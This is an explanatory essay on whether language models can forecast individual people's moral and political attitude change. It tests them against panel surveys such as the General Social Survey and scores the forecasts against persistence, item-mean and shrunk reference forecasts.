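# Testing AI forecasts of value change against long-running attitude surveys

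## The proposal and the background it needs

Some surveys interview the same people repeatedly over many years and record how each person's moral and political opinions change. Researchers can use these records to test whether a language model, an artificial intelligence (AI) program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can forecast such changes. They give the model a person's early answers, ask it to predict the later ones, and compare its predictions with the person's actual later answers. Interest in the test comes from a more ambitious proposal that AI could predict what someone would value after ideal reflection, an outcome nobody can observe.

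To illustrate the procedure, suppose that interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults that began in 1972, spoke to a woman in 2010 and again in 2014. *General Social Surveys, 2006-2014 Panel Codebook* (Smith and Schapiro, 2017) gives the exact wording of the three questions that matter here. The interviewers ask her whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong (code 1), almost always wrong (2), wrong only sometimes (3) or not wrong at all (4). They ask whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she wants one for any reason. They also show her a card with a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the government ought to reduce income differences and 7 means that it should leave them alone.

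The model receives only the 2010 answers. Its forecast is compared with a persistence forecast, which assumes that she will repeat her 2010 answers.

| Question | Her answer, 2010 | Model's forecast for 2014 | Her answer, 2014 | Model's error | Persistence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations (1–4) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 point of a possible 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Abortion for any reason | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
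| Reducing income differences (1–7) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

If we express each error as a fraction of the largest possible error, the three errors average 0.22 for the model and 0.39 for the persistence forecast. The model's whole advantage comes from one question. On another, about income differences, it forecast a move in the wrong direction, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

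A real test repeats this over many people, though fewer than the size of the survey suggests. The GSS panel that started in 2010 had 2,044 members, of whom 1,304 gave a final interview in 2014. Marsden and Smith explain in *Overview* (2016) that interviewers usually ask each attitude question to a random two-thirds of respondents, to fit in more questions. Judging by the counts, the income question went to a different two-thirds from the other two questions, so roughly 600 people would have heard all three in 2010, before anyone dropped out.

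### Why anyone wants this test

Several philosophers have explained what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, by appeal to an idealized judge. Roderick Firth's version, from 1952, was a fully informed and impartial observer whose reactions settle moral questions. Firth's observer is nobody in particular, but later writers idealized the person whose good or reasons were in question. Richard Brandt asked which of someone's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what they would want their actual self to want if they had full information and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith similarly held that you have reason to do what a fully informed and fully rational version of you would want or advise you to do. The details of these ideal-adviser theories remain unsettled even among the people who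 developed them. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his own earlier account of how we can use reasoning to criticize the things we want for their own sake.

Anyone who wants to act on such a theory has to find out what the idealized person would say. An AI might simulate that person by starting from what is known about someone's character, opinions and circumstances and working out where they would end up after idealized reflection, a hypothetical process in which they have full information, sound reasoning and enough time. No one has ever completed this process, so there is no record against which to check the simulation, and a confident, well-written answer could be wrong without anybody noticing. The proposal is to test the model instead on ordinary drift, the change in people's attitudes that actually happens over the years, which does leave a record. It is unclear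 how much a good result would tell us about reflection, since people also change their minds through habit, fashion or hardship, but the test would at least show when the model predicts drift badly.

### Panels and repeated cross-sections

Whether a survey suits the test depends on whether it is a panel or a repeated cross-section. A panel interviews the same people repeatedly, in rounds called waves. A repeated cross-section asks the same questions of a new sample each time. For most of its history the GSS has been a repeated cross-section. Marsden and Smith consider this the best design for measuring change in a population, but point out that it does not measure change in individuals. Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS added panels, interviewing people who entered in 2006, 2008 and 2010 twice more at two-year intervals. It went back to fresh samples in 2016.

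The difference matters more than it may seem. Here is a population of four people and their views on a policy. Ruth dies in 2012, the year Uri becomes old enough for an adult survey.

| | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Against | Against | (dead) |
| Sam | For | Against | Against |
| Tess | Against | For | For |
| Uri | (aged 12) | (aged 16) | For |
| **Share of adults in favour** | **1 in 3** | **1 in 3** | **2 in 3** |

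Between 2006 and 2010, two of the three adults reverse their opinions, but the share in favour stays the same. The share then doubles between 2010 and 2014, although nobody changes their mind. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that people kept their opinions until 2010 and then changed their minds in favour of the policy.

Sociologists call the process in the later period cohort replacement: older people die, younger people with different views take their place, and overall opinion shifts even if nobody changes their mind. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in the GSS panels and concluded that the results fit cohort replacement better than they fit adults steadily revising their views. So a model could forecast the percentages for 2014 very well without being able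 to predict which people, if any, would change their views.

Even a panel's published totals have this limitation. Among people who gave a definite answer in the 2010 GSS panel, 45% said at the start that same-sex relations are always wrong, and 40% said so in 2014 (unweighted). The fall could mean that a modest number of people softened their views, that a great many people changed their minds in both directions, or that nobody did and those who disapproved were more likely to drop out. Over a third of the panel had left by the last wave. Distinguishing between these explanations requires linking each person's answers across the waves, which a panel makes possible.

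The table below lists the panels that matter most for this kind of test.

| Panel | Country | Years | Interval between waves | Moral and political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (GSS) panels | United States | 2006–14, as three panels of three waves | Two years | Abortion, sexual morality, free speech, race, gender roles, public spending, redistribution |
| LISS (Longitudinal Internet Studies for the Social Sciences) | Netherlands | Since 2007 | One year for the core questionnaires | Politics and values, religion, immigration, gender roles |
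| Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) | Germany | Since 1984 | One year | Party leaning and political interest; life goals and other values in some waves |
| UK Household Longitudinal Study (UKHLS) | United Kingdom | Since 2009 | One year | Party support; gender roles and environmental attitudes in some waves |
| American National Election Studies (ANES) panels | United States | Several separate panels, including 1956–60, 1972–76 and one that began in 2016 | Mostly two to four years; much shorter in 2008–09 | Party, ideology, abortion, race, the role of government |

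No panel here is ideal. The GSS has the richest set of moral questions, but it followed each person for only four years. SOEP and the UKHLS have followed some people for much longer, but they are household surveys that mainly cover income, work and health, and they include only a handful of questions on moral opinions, at irregular intervals. LISS falls between these, with regular questionnaires on values and many waves.

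All of these files already hold the later answers, so a test on them is a backtest, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened using only information from before them. This avoids a ten-year wait for the result, but a language model's training data may include text about the period it is forecasting. If that data included a few thousand articles on how American opinion shifted after 2010, the model would have an advantage in forecasting our invented respondent's later answers, and the score would not reveal it.

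Researchers usually use the model as a simulated respondent, giving it facts about a real person, or that person's past answers, and asking it to answer as that person would. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with LISS in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*. They used 2023 as the dividing line and drew a sample of 500 people for each of two prediction tasks. In the simplest version, the model received 34 background facts about a person, such as age, household and income bracket. Fuller versions added a written summary of the person's answers from before 2023, and then the individual past answers that looked most relevant to the question. The model chose from the same options as the person, and the researchers compared its choices with the person's actual answers.

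### Three targets for a forecast

"Forecasting someone's values" can mean at least three things in such a test: predicting their later answer, predicting how their answer changes from one wave to the next, or predicting change that lasts into later waves. A model can do well on one of these and fail at the others.

One GSS question gives a sense of how much they differ. In this question, which Kiley and Vaisey use as a worked example, interviewers asked whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Across the three panels, 2,259 people answered yes or no in all three interviews, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and the second.

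The later answer is the easiest target to score well on. A persistence forecast, which repeats each person's earlier answer, is right for about 89% of people at the second wave, because 2,002 of them did not switch. A model that also reached 89% might understand these people deeply or might be copying their earlier answers, and the score alone would not be enough to tell which. Withholding the earlier answer to the same question prevents copying but does not make the exercise a test of change. Jia and colleagues did this by asking the model to predict answers to the regular LISS questionnaires from one-off surveys, or the reverse. Their design tests how well a model can infer one opinion from others, but not whether it can predict when a person will change their answer.

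Forecasting the change means identifying the 257, and the persistence forecast is useless for this because it never picks anyone. On a scale with more than two points, the model also has to get the direction and size of the change right. This is a much harder task, but still not quite the right one, because some people switch only because they misheard the question, never had a firm view, or had just watched something upsetting on the news. Also, someone who happened to give an unusually extreme answer at the first wave will probably give a milder one at the second, so a model that always predicts a move back toward the middle will appear to forecast change when it is only reacting to an outlier.

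Measuring durable change requires the third wave. Of the 257 people who switched answers between the first two waves, 147 gave the new answer again two years later. Many would have done so even if nobody's opinion had changed. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion and occasionally gives the opposite answer by accident. When such a person's first two answers disagree, the accident is equally likely to have happened at either interview, so about half of the switchers, roughly 129 people, should repeat their second answer at the third interview. The evidence for lasting change is the excess over that half, which is about 18 people, or fewer than 1% of those who answered. Three waves are enough to estimate roughly how many of the 147 changed for good, but not to identify them, which is a serious problem for a test meant to score forecasts person by person.

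The proposal nevertheless needs durable change as its target. Ideal-adviser theorists care about where a person would end up after thinking things through, and an opinion that appears in 2012 and is gone by 2014 is a poor proxy for that. The invented respondent from 2010, for example, went from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", and the model earned a better score for forecasting much of that move. But we can't tell from two interviews whether she had come to a new view of same-sex relationships or gave an answer in 2014 that she would have taken back by 2016.

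## How much lasting change the panels contain

A third interview goes some way towards settling that doubt, and Kiley and Vaisey designed a test around it. They compare two statistical models of where survey answers come from (equations about people, which have nothing to do with language models). In the active updating model, people start from the answer they gave last time and add whatever has influenced them since:

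yᵢₜ = yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + vᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is person i's answer at wave t, and vᵢₜ is the sum of the new influences. Any change becomes the starting point for the person's next answer, so it lasts until something else changes their answer. Kiley and Vaisey call any move to a new baseline "updating", whether the person followed a fashion or heard a good argument.

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, Uᵢ, which dates from before the first interview:

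yᵢₜ = Uᵢ + vᵢₜ

Passing influences still push a person's answer up or down, but the person returns to the baseline by the next wave.

If a man answers the seven-point GSS question about income differences with a 2 in 2010 and a 6 in 2012, active updating and settled dispositions lead to different forecasts for 2014. Under active updating, his view has changed by four points and the change will last, so the best forecast is 6, and his 2010 answer adds no further information. Under settled dispositions, his underlying tendency never changed and the two answers are equally good measures of it, so the best estimate of that tendency, and the forecast for 2014, is their average, 4.

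One man's third answer can't decide between the models, because he might say 6 again by chance. With many people, though, it is possible to estimate which of the two earlier answers is the better guide to the third. Kiley and Vaisey combine the models in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

E(y₃) is the expected third answer, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If people answered at random, β would be 0 and the best forecast for everyone would be the average answer. The most important parameter is φ, which divides the weight between the two earlier answers. If people keep returning to a baseline, the two answers should count equally, so φ should be 0.5. If changes last, the first answer should add nothing to the forecast once the second is known, so φ should be 1.

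Suppose the average answer is 4 at every wave and β is 0.7, which makes α 1.2. The forecast for the man who answered 2 and then 6 is 4.0 if φ is 0.5, about 4.3 if φ is 0.6, and 5.4 if φ is 1. Even the last forecast is below 6, because a β below 1 pulls every forecast towards the average.

### What the General Social Survey panels show

For each of their 183 items, Kiley and Vaisey checked whether a model that let φ vary was better than one that fixed it at 0.5. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit and penalizes extra parameters. The fixed model had the better BIC for 75 items, about 40%, so those items showed no sign of lasting change. They include many of the questions on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Most of the other items showed some sign of it, usually faint, and the majority of all φ estimates lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

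The simpler count used earlier for abortion after rape gives a similar result for abortion for any reason. In a blog post about the same data, *Nobody (really) changes*, Kiley found that 424 of the 2,297 people who answered three times gave different answers at the first two interviews. If all of those changes were accidental, about 212 of the 424 would have repeated their second answer at the third interview, and 227 did. The excess of 15 is small enough to be chance.

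Kiley takes those 15 as the estimated number of people who changed for good, which is probably too low. Anyone who really changed is also among the 424, and the calculation counts half of them as accidents. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 30 people, or 1.3% of the sample. The same correction raises the estimate in the earlier example, on abortion after rape, from 18 people to about 37. Kiley and Vaisey use the uncorrected calculation to estimate that lasting change affects less than 1% of people on most items over two years and never more than 5%, so it would still be rare if those figures were doubled.

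The exceptions matter to anyone choosing questions for a backtest. On 22 of the 108 items with some sign of updating, younger and older people differed fairly consistently in how much they updated, and on most of these younger people updated more. All sign of lasting change disappeared after the age of 30 on whether most people can be trusted and on whether respondents call themselves liberal or conservative. Older people updated more on eight items. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because few people have to think about this until their own parents are old.

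High-profile issues are another exception. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, and the one on same-sex marriage was among the strongest in its group. The panels ran while leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage and some leading Republicans began to support it. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that few issues can get this much attention at once, so few opinions can move this way in any period.

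Changes in public behaviour were also more likely to last. Someone who starts going to church or meeting friends in a bar gets to know people who expect to see them again, while private opinions aren't reinforced by comparable social pressure. Among the political items, party identification showed some of the strongest evidence of lasting change, at all ages, while identification as liberal or conservative showed little. The authors infer that some people change parties to fit their general outlook, but very few change their outlook to fit their party.

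Some of the highest estimates of φ have little to do with people's values. The highest is for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. When Kiley and Vaisey estimated it for each panel separately, φ was 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012. People in that panel gave lasting new answers because Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush between the first and second interviews, so the question was now about a different president. In the panel from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was president throughout, φ was only 0.57.

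A year later, the same two researchers applied a different method to the same data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021). They fitted models to the averages, variances and covariances of all three waves at once, whereas in the earlier test they had only tried to predict the last answer. The new method can therefore use responses from people who give the same answer twice and then a different one. If people have fixed baselines, an unusual answer is equally likely at any wave, but if their changes last, the first and third answers should be further apart than either is from the second.

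Analysing the three panels separately produced 536 datasets, each consisting of one item in one panel. A settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and an active updating model in 16%, with the rest too close to call. Among the items that appeared in all three panels, the settled dispositions model fitted better every time for 69, and the active updating model did so for 3, which were reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home. None of these three is a moral or political opinion. Gun ownership is almost a test of the method, since a gun stays in the home until somebody gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should last. Even the simplest model, in which every answer is a fixed tendency plus noise and the population average never moves, fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably.

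The second study is weaker confirmation than it looks because it uses the same people and questions, so it checks the method but adds no new evidence about Americans. Splitting the sample three ways also makes rare changes harder to detect. Vaisey and Kiley found 58 items that favoured one model in one panel and the other model in another, and they think some of these reflect real change at a rate too low to show up in every panel.

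Error in the answers is a deeper problem, because it pulls φ towards 0.5 even when changes last. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this, but a made-up population shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every two years everyone's position moves in a random direction, typically by about a third of the standard deviation of people's positions, and that nobody drifts back except by chance. Suppose also that the survey's retest reliability is about 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in answers would repeat if interviewers asked again before anyone's views had changed. Everyone is then an active updater, yet φ comes out at about 0.57, an ordinary value for a GSS item. So the GSS results rule out frequent large conversions, but they are compatible with a lot of slow movement.

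### Longer panels, and the question of how much

Philipp Lersch argued in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023) that slow movement should be easier to see over a longer period. He also objected to the choice between the two models. Under active updating, only the previous answer matters, but an early experience can have a delayed effect, as when someone's childhood begins to shape their views on family life only once they have a family. Lersch proposed that each person's answers fluctuate around a straight line of their own, which may slope up, slope down or stay flat.

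He fitted all three models to 428 measures from six long-running household panels in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States. Depending on the question, people had answered 3 to 18 times over 3 to 36 years. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues summarize the results in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They report that the sloping lines fitted best for 297 measures, settled dispositions for 112 and active updating for none, with the remaining 19 inconclusive.

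Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that these results disagree less with the American findings than they seem to, even though most adults now appear to change on most things. Lersch's slopes were shallow, with people moving by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, that is a seventh of a point per decade. Individuals may have moved further if moves in opposite directions cancel out in this average. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some lasting change on most items.

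Part of the disagreement comes from asking whether people change at all. The answer depends on the size of the sample, the number of waves and the fineness of the scale, because a big enough survey will detect even a trivial slope. Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured how much people change. They fitted Lersch's sloping lines to 609 items, drawn from his six panels and the GSS, and divided the variance in the answers into three parts. One part, V(D), comes from stable differences between people, taken at the midpoint of each person's time in the panel. Another, V(C), comes from steady change within people. The rest is fluctuation and error. Their main measure leaves out the fluctuation:

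ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

The median ω was 0.094, and no item exceeded 0.26. Stable differences typically made up 55–70% of an item's total variance, fluctuation and error 22–37%, and steady change only 3–8%. The table gives results for some of the GSS items that a backtest might use.

| GSS item | Stable differences | Steady change | Fluctuation and error | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 88% | 6% | 5% | 0.07 |
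| Liberal or conservative | 75% | 7% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Same-sex relations | 83% | 4% | 13% | 0.04 |
| Same-sex marriage | 82% | 4% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Abortion for any reason | 76% | 2% | 22% | 0.03 |
| Abortion, seven questions combined | 84% | 6% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Reducing income differences | 68% | 4% | 28% | 0.05 |
| Extramarital sex | 64% | 14% | 22% | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the executive branch | 56% | 17% | 27% | 0.24 |

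(The party identification row adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

Same-sex marriage stood out in Kiley and Vaisey's test as an issue on which people made lasting changes. That finding is compatible with its unremarkable ω here, because Americans already differed so much on the question that four years of individual change added little to the spread.

ω can be low even when everyone's position has changed. Suppose that people's positions have a standard deviation of 1, and that over three equally spaced waves each person moves steadily up or down by a total of 0.5. Ignoring error, ω would be only 0.04, because it compares change during the panel with all the differences people had accumulated before it, including those that developed in adulthood. A low ω is therefore good evidence that adult change over a few years doesn't explain why people disagree, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster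 would have nothing to forecast.

The ω values for single items are also unreliable. The GSS asks people to rate how intelligent and how hard-working white and black Americans are. On intelligence, ω is 0.01 for the question about white people and 0.23 for the one about black people. On hard work the pattern is reversed, with 0.23 for white people and 0.00 for black people. It is hard to see why real opinions would behave like this, so a high ω alone is not a good reason to choose an item for a backtest. The high figure for extramarital sex might not appear in another panel.

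Items about personal values and everyday morality are better represented in some European panels. In the British Household Panel Survey (1991 to 2008), ω was about 0.2 for the importance people attach to money, a good job and good friends. In the Swiss Household Panel, it was also about 0.2 for attitudes to lying in one's own interest, cheating on taxes and avoiding public transport fares. But the Swiss question about failing to report damage to a parked car had an ω of zero, so the same caution applies.

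Edelmann and colleagues concluded that, for any given question, a longer window reveals more change. When they removed each person's last wave from 249 items and estimated ω again, the shorter window gave a lower value, with a few exceptions. Across different items, however, those with a longer run had slightly lower values of ω after adjusting for topic and panel. They concluded that surveys tend to keep asking the kinds of question on which people change least. The difference in window length probably explains part of the gap between the GSS, where ω averaged 0.07 over four years, and the American Panel Study of Income Dynamics, where it averaged 0.12. Some of the rest may be because younger people answered many of the Panel Study's questions.

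If people's answers do follow slopes, new social roles and surroundings may explain them, as Lersch suggested, though he didn't measure these directly. Studies of particular experiences have found mostly small effects. Edelmann and colleagues cite work by Broćić and Miles on education and moral attitudes, in which the largest effect came from graduate degrees in the humanities, arts and social sciences. Those degrees moved people by about 0.2 standard deviations on a measure of moral relativism, compared with people who had no college degree. Turgut Keskintürk's *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (2024) found that the major transitions of adult life do little to shift political orientation. A language model could use marriage, parenthood or a new job to forecast a person's politics, but these facts seem to carry little information about how those politics will change.

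### People who have no opinion to change

The settled dispositions model allows for two kinds of respondent. One has a firm view and reports it with occasional errors. The other has no view, picks an answer to be polite and picks afresh two years later. Neither makes a lasting change, so φ doesn't distinguish between them, but β is high when most respondents have firm views and low when most have none.

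The political scientist Philip Converse called the second sort of answer a non-attitude. His evidence came from the ANES panel of 1956–60, particularly a question on whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Individual answers were unstable, but those from 1956 predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that the public consisted of a group with fixed opinions and a larger group answering more or less at random. His reasoning anticipates the three-wave test, in which the first and second answers predict the third equally well if the baseline doesn't move.

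Converse's model had no category for people who change their minds and stay changed, so it could not be used to estimate how many there were. Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi added this category in 2001 using a mixture model, which treats a sample as a blend of hidden groups and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each. They applied it to a Swiss panel on measures against pollution, with groups for stable opinions, wavering answers and durable change. The durable changers were a small minority, which broadly supported Converse.

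More recent data support Converse on some questions and not on others. The GSS item closest to his is about whether the government should do more to solve the country's problems or leave them to individuals and private businesses. Edelmann and colleagues estimated its ω at practically zero and attributed 37% of the variance to fluctuation and error. Kiley and Vaisey found so little consistency in answers to the items on racial stereotypes that they questioned whether the GSS should keep those items. But they also found people consistent on abortion, same-sex marriage, marijuana legalization and some much less prominent policies, which is more real opinion than Converse's theory would predict.

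Non-attitudes complicate the test because they produce a lot of apparent change that no one could forecast. Whether a language model predicts one correctly is a matter of luck, not of how well it understands the respondent. Such answers are also of no use to an ideal-adviser theorist, because someone who picks a number to be polite has not revealed a view that reflection could improve.

### Who changed?

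A backtest that scores individual forecasts also requires identifying which people changed. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) show in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that the average change in a population is the product of three things: the proportion of people who changed, how far they moved, and the balance between upward and downward moves. An average rise of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved up by 0.1, that a tenth of the population moved up by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, or that 55% moved up by a full standard deviation and 45% moved down by the same amount.

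If measurement were perfect, lasting change could be read directly from each person's answers. To find out what can be learned from real answers, which contain measurement error, Keskintürk and colleagues simulated a million populations with different combinations of the three quantities and different levels of reliability. They kept the 911 whose patterns of individual change closely matched the GSS answers on legalizing marijuana. The direction of change was similar in most of these populations, and in the median case about 82% of the people who changed moved towards legalization. But the number of people who changed varied, and populations in which many people had moved slightly fitted the data as well as those in which a few had moved a long way.

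Kiley and Vaisey had found only weak updating on the marijuana question and attributed the rise in support mainly to cohort replacement. But if everyone shifts in the same direction by the same amount, the constant in their equation, α, absorbs the shift and φ does not capture it. Support also rose among people who completed all three GSS panel interviews, so individual change may have contributed more than φ indicates.

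On abortion for any reason, most of the populations that fit the data had little change of any kind. When moves in the two directions were evenly balanced, though, the data could again reflect either a few large changes or many small ones. Keskintürk and colleagues also used an American study that questioned people every two weeks for a year, analysing 213 people's answers about spending to control immigration. Even with 17 waves, a wide range of populations still fit the data.

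They then tried to identify the individuals who had changed, using simulated populations in which they knew the right answer. They gave their method the true number of changers and the true balance between directions of change, which a researcher with real data would not have. The method correctly classified 43% of the true changers in a simulation based on the marijuana data, 36% in one based on abortion and 61% in the one with 17 waves. Half of the population in the marijuana simulation had changed, so a random selection would also have caught a good share of them. Over 360 further scenarios the figure ranged from 8% to 74%, and it was higher when there were more waves and the answers were more reliable.

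A backtest on a short panel therefore has no reliable list of people whose views changed lastingly to score a forecast against. If a model predicts that a woman will come to accept abortion, and she says "no" in 2010 and "yes" in both 2012 and 2014, the forecast may have been right or the 2010 answer may have been a slip. Good forecasts can still score better on average across many people, but her later answers can't establish that the model was right about her.

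### Where a backtest could find enough change

Two years is too short an interval for testing forecasts on most moral questions. On the corrected count, about 1.3% of people make a lasting change on abortion, for any reason, between one GSS interview and the next. A random sample of 500 people, the size that Jia and colleagues drew for each of their tasks, would contain six or seven of them, and about 86 others whose answers changed without a lasting change in their views. Correctly identifying all six or seven would barely improve a model's overall score.

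The household panels offer intervals of ten years or more, which gives slow changes time to add up. Researchers can also compare the average of several early answers with the average of several late ones, so that a single unusual answer has less effect. This requires many waves, which limits the choice of questions, because the panels with the longest histories ask relatively few about morality. A question asked three times in fifteen years covers a long interval but allows little averaging at either end.

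Combining related questions also helps. In the table above, fluctuation and error account for 22% of the variance in the single question about abortion for any reason but only 10% in the scale that combines seven abortion questions. The scale can register small shifts that a single yes-or-no question would usually miss, such as a person coming to accept abortion in one more circumstance. Edelmann and colleagues found that items with more response options showed more steady change, and suggested that when people move, they often go only from "agree" to "strongly agree".

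Restricting a test to people under 30 would help less than one might expect, because 86 of the 108 GSS items with any sign of updating showed no consistent difference between younger and older people. Education may be as useful as age in choosing whom to study. For more than 80% of the GSS items, steady change made up a larger share of the systematic variance among people without a college degree than among graduates. On liberal or conservative identification, the share was almost four times as large. A sample of students and recent graduates, which is often the easiest to recruit, would be suitably young but more educated than is ideal for such a test.

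The evidence of lasting change in the GSS period is strongest for party identification and same-sex marriage, and people report their views on both consistently. Confidence in institutions and satisfaction with one's finances change more, but forecasting them largely means forecasting elections and the economy. Same-sex marriage comes closest to what the proposal needs because it is a moral question on which some adults changed their minds and did not change back. But it is also one of the most heavily reported opinion shifts of the period, so a language model's training data likely includes the outcome.

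## How to score a forecast of individual change

A fair test compares the model with the best forecast that someone could make without special insight. A persistence forecast, which assumes that each person will repeat their old answer, is easy to beat. A model beats it by correctly predicting that a woman will come to accept same-sex relationships, but a model can also beat it without predicting any real change.

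Weather forecasters have worked on this problem for decades. They distinguish accuracy, which is how close a forecast comes to what happened, from skill, which CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide to the subject, defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The usual skill score is

S = 1 − MSE_model / MSE_reference

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual answer, averaged over people. S compares the forecasts' MSE with that of a reference forecast. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the reference, and negative for less accurate ones. The same forecasts can have a high or a low S, depending on the reference.

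### Reference forecasts, from weakest to strongest

In the table, μ is the item mean, y is the person's last answer, ȳ is the average of their earlier answers to the same question, and r is the correlation between people's answers at two waves.

| Reference forecast | Prediction for the later answer | Information about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | μ | None |
| Persistence | y | Last answer |
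| Shrunk last answer | μ + r(y − μ) | Last answer |
| Shrunk average | μ + w(ȳ − μ) | All earlier answers to the question |
| Regression | Formula fitted to other panel members | Earlier answers to any question, age, education and so on |

Language models often fail to beat the item mean, which is the same prediction for everybody. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) calculated this mean from other participants' answers, so that nobody's own answer was used to predict it. In all four public datasets they examined, the mean was more accurate than a language model given information about each person, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100.

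Persistence is usually better than the item mean, but not always. If answers have a variance of 1 at each wave, the item mean has an MSE of 1 and persistence has an MSE of 2(1 − r), so persistence is worse when r is below 0.5.

Shrinking the last answer towards the item mean improves on both persistence and the item mean. Suppose the average on a seven-point scale is 4, r is 0.6, and a woman answers 7. Persistence predicts another 7, while the shrunk forecast keeps 60% of her three-point deviation and predicts 5.8. The shrunk forecast's MSE is 1 − r², which is never higher than the MSE of either alternative. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) made the same point about weather forecasts, where climatology, the long-run record for a place, corresponds to the item mean. Meteorologists had known for about thirty years that the best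 mix of climatology and persistence beats either alone, but they had hardly ever used it as the reference. Murphy warned that many operational weather forecasts would appear less skilful if they did.

When a person has answered in several earlier waves, the average of their answers is a better starting point than the last one, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The average also needs less shrinking. For m earlier answers the weight is w = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r), so with r at 0.6 the forecast keeps 60% of the deviation after one answer and 75% after two. The formula assumes settled dispositions, so if people's views change, recent answers should count for more.

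In research on phone apps that monitor mood, an algorithm can appear impressive without detecting a single good or bad day. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reports that in some datasets, guessing that each person is always in their average mood explains over 80% of the variance. Yet around 77% of the studies it reviewed, which used sensor data to predict how people felt, made no comparison with the person's own baseline.

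It is hard to know in advance which simple forecast will do best. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared several on seven datasets from health apps. The user's last answer was the best forecast on four datasets, and the average of their past answers was best on the other three. These forecasts sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models. Murphy's rule is to use the most accurate simple forecast, which means calculating all of them.

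The regression is the hardest reference to beat. A researcher fits it to panel members with both early and late answers, then applies it to other people. The fit can capture how much to shrink predictions, which other questions improve them, and whether young people or churchgoers tended to move in one direction. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to limit overfitting, to the records that the language models had received. They scored predictions by the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations from the item mean, which they call de-meaned R². In one dataset the regression reached 15.4% and the language model 5.3%. They don't present this as an equal comparison, because the regression was also trained on other participants' answers to the target questions.

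In a backtest, a regression trained on other people's 2014 answers uses information about how opinion had moved by 2014, which no forecaster in 2010 could have had. Researchers using the GSS could avoid this by fitting the regression to the 2006–2010 panel and using it to predict changes in the 2010–2014 panel. The regression trained on 2014 answers is still useful for estimating how much anyone could have predicted from the same records.

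### An illustration in which nobody changes

Suppose the answers to a question have a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from fixed differences between people's dispositions and 0.4 is noise that is independent at each wave. These figures are illustrative, but Ahn and colleagues measured a similar stable share, 61%, in a survey that people took twice.

| Forecast | MSE if nobody changes | Less error than persistence | MSE with some durable change |
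|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 1.00 | −25% | 1.05 |
| Persistence | 0.80 | 0% | 0.85 |
| Shrunk last answer | 0.64 | 20% | 0.69 |
| Shrunk average of two earlier answers | 0.55 | 31% | 0.60 |
| Disposition known exactly | 0.40 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Disposition and change both known exactly | 0.40 | 50% | 0.40 |

Persistence has an MSE of 0.80 because both the old answer and the new one contain noise. The shrunk last answer has an MSE of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. It therefore "explains" 20% of the observed change between waves, even though no one in this population has changed. Averaging two earlier waves raises the figure to 31%. A forecast based on each person's exact disposition would explain 50%, and the remaining error would be noise in the later answer, which nobody can predict.

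A forecast that shrinks each person's earlier answer toward the average can beat persistence, which assumes that answers stay the same, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time (regression to the mean). An evaluator who compared the shrunk forecast only with persistence might credit it with insight into how people mature or moderate their views. Language models are likely to benefit from this because their predictions are often bunched too close together. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the predictions for a typical question had only about half to two-thirds of the spread of the human answers.

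Now suppose that people also change durably between the second and third waves, by amounts that are unrelated to their dispositions and have a variance of 0.05. The last column of the table shows the errors in forecasting the third answer. Durable change makes up about 6% of the variance in observed change between those waves, which is 0.85. A forecaster who already knows everyone's disposition would lower the error only from 0.45 to 0.40 by predicting every durable change perfectly.

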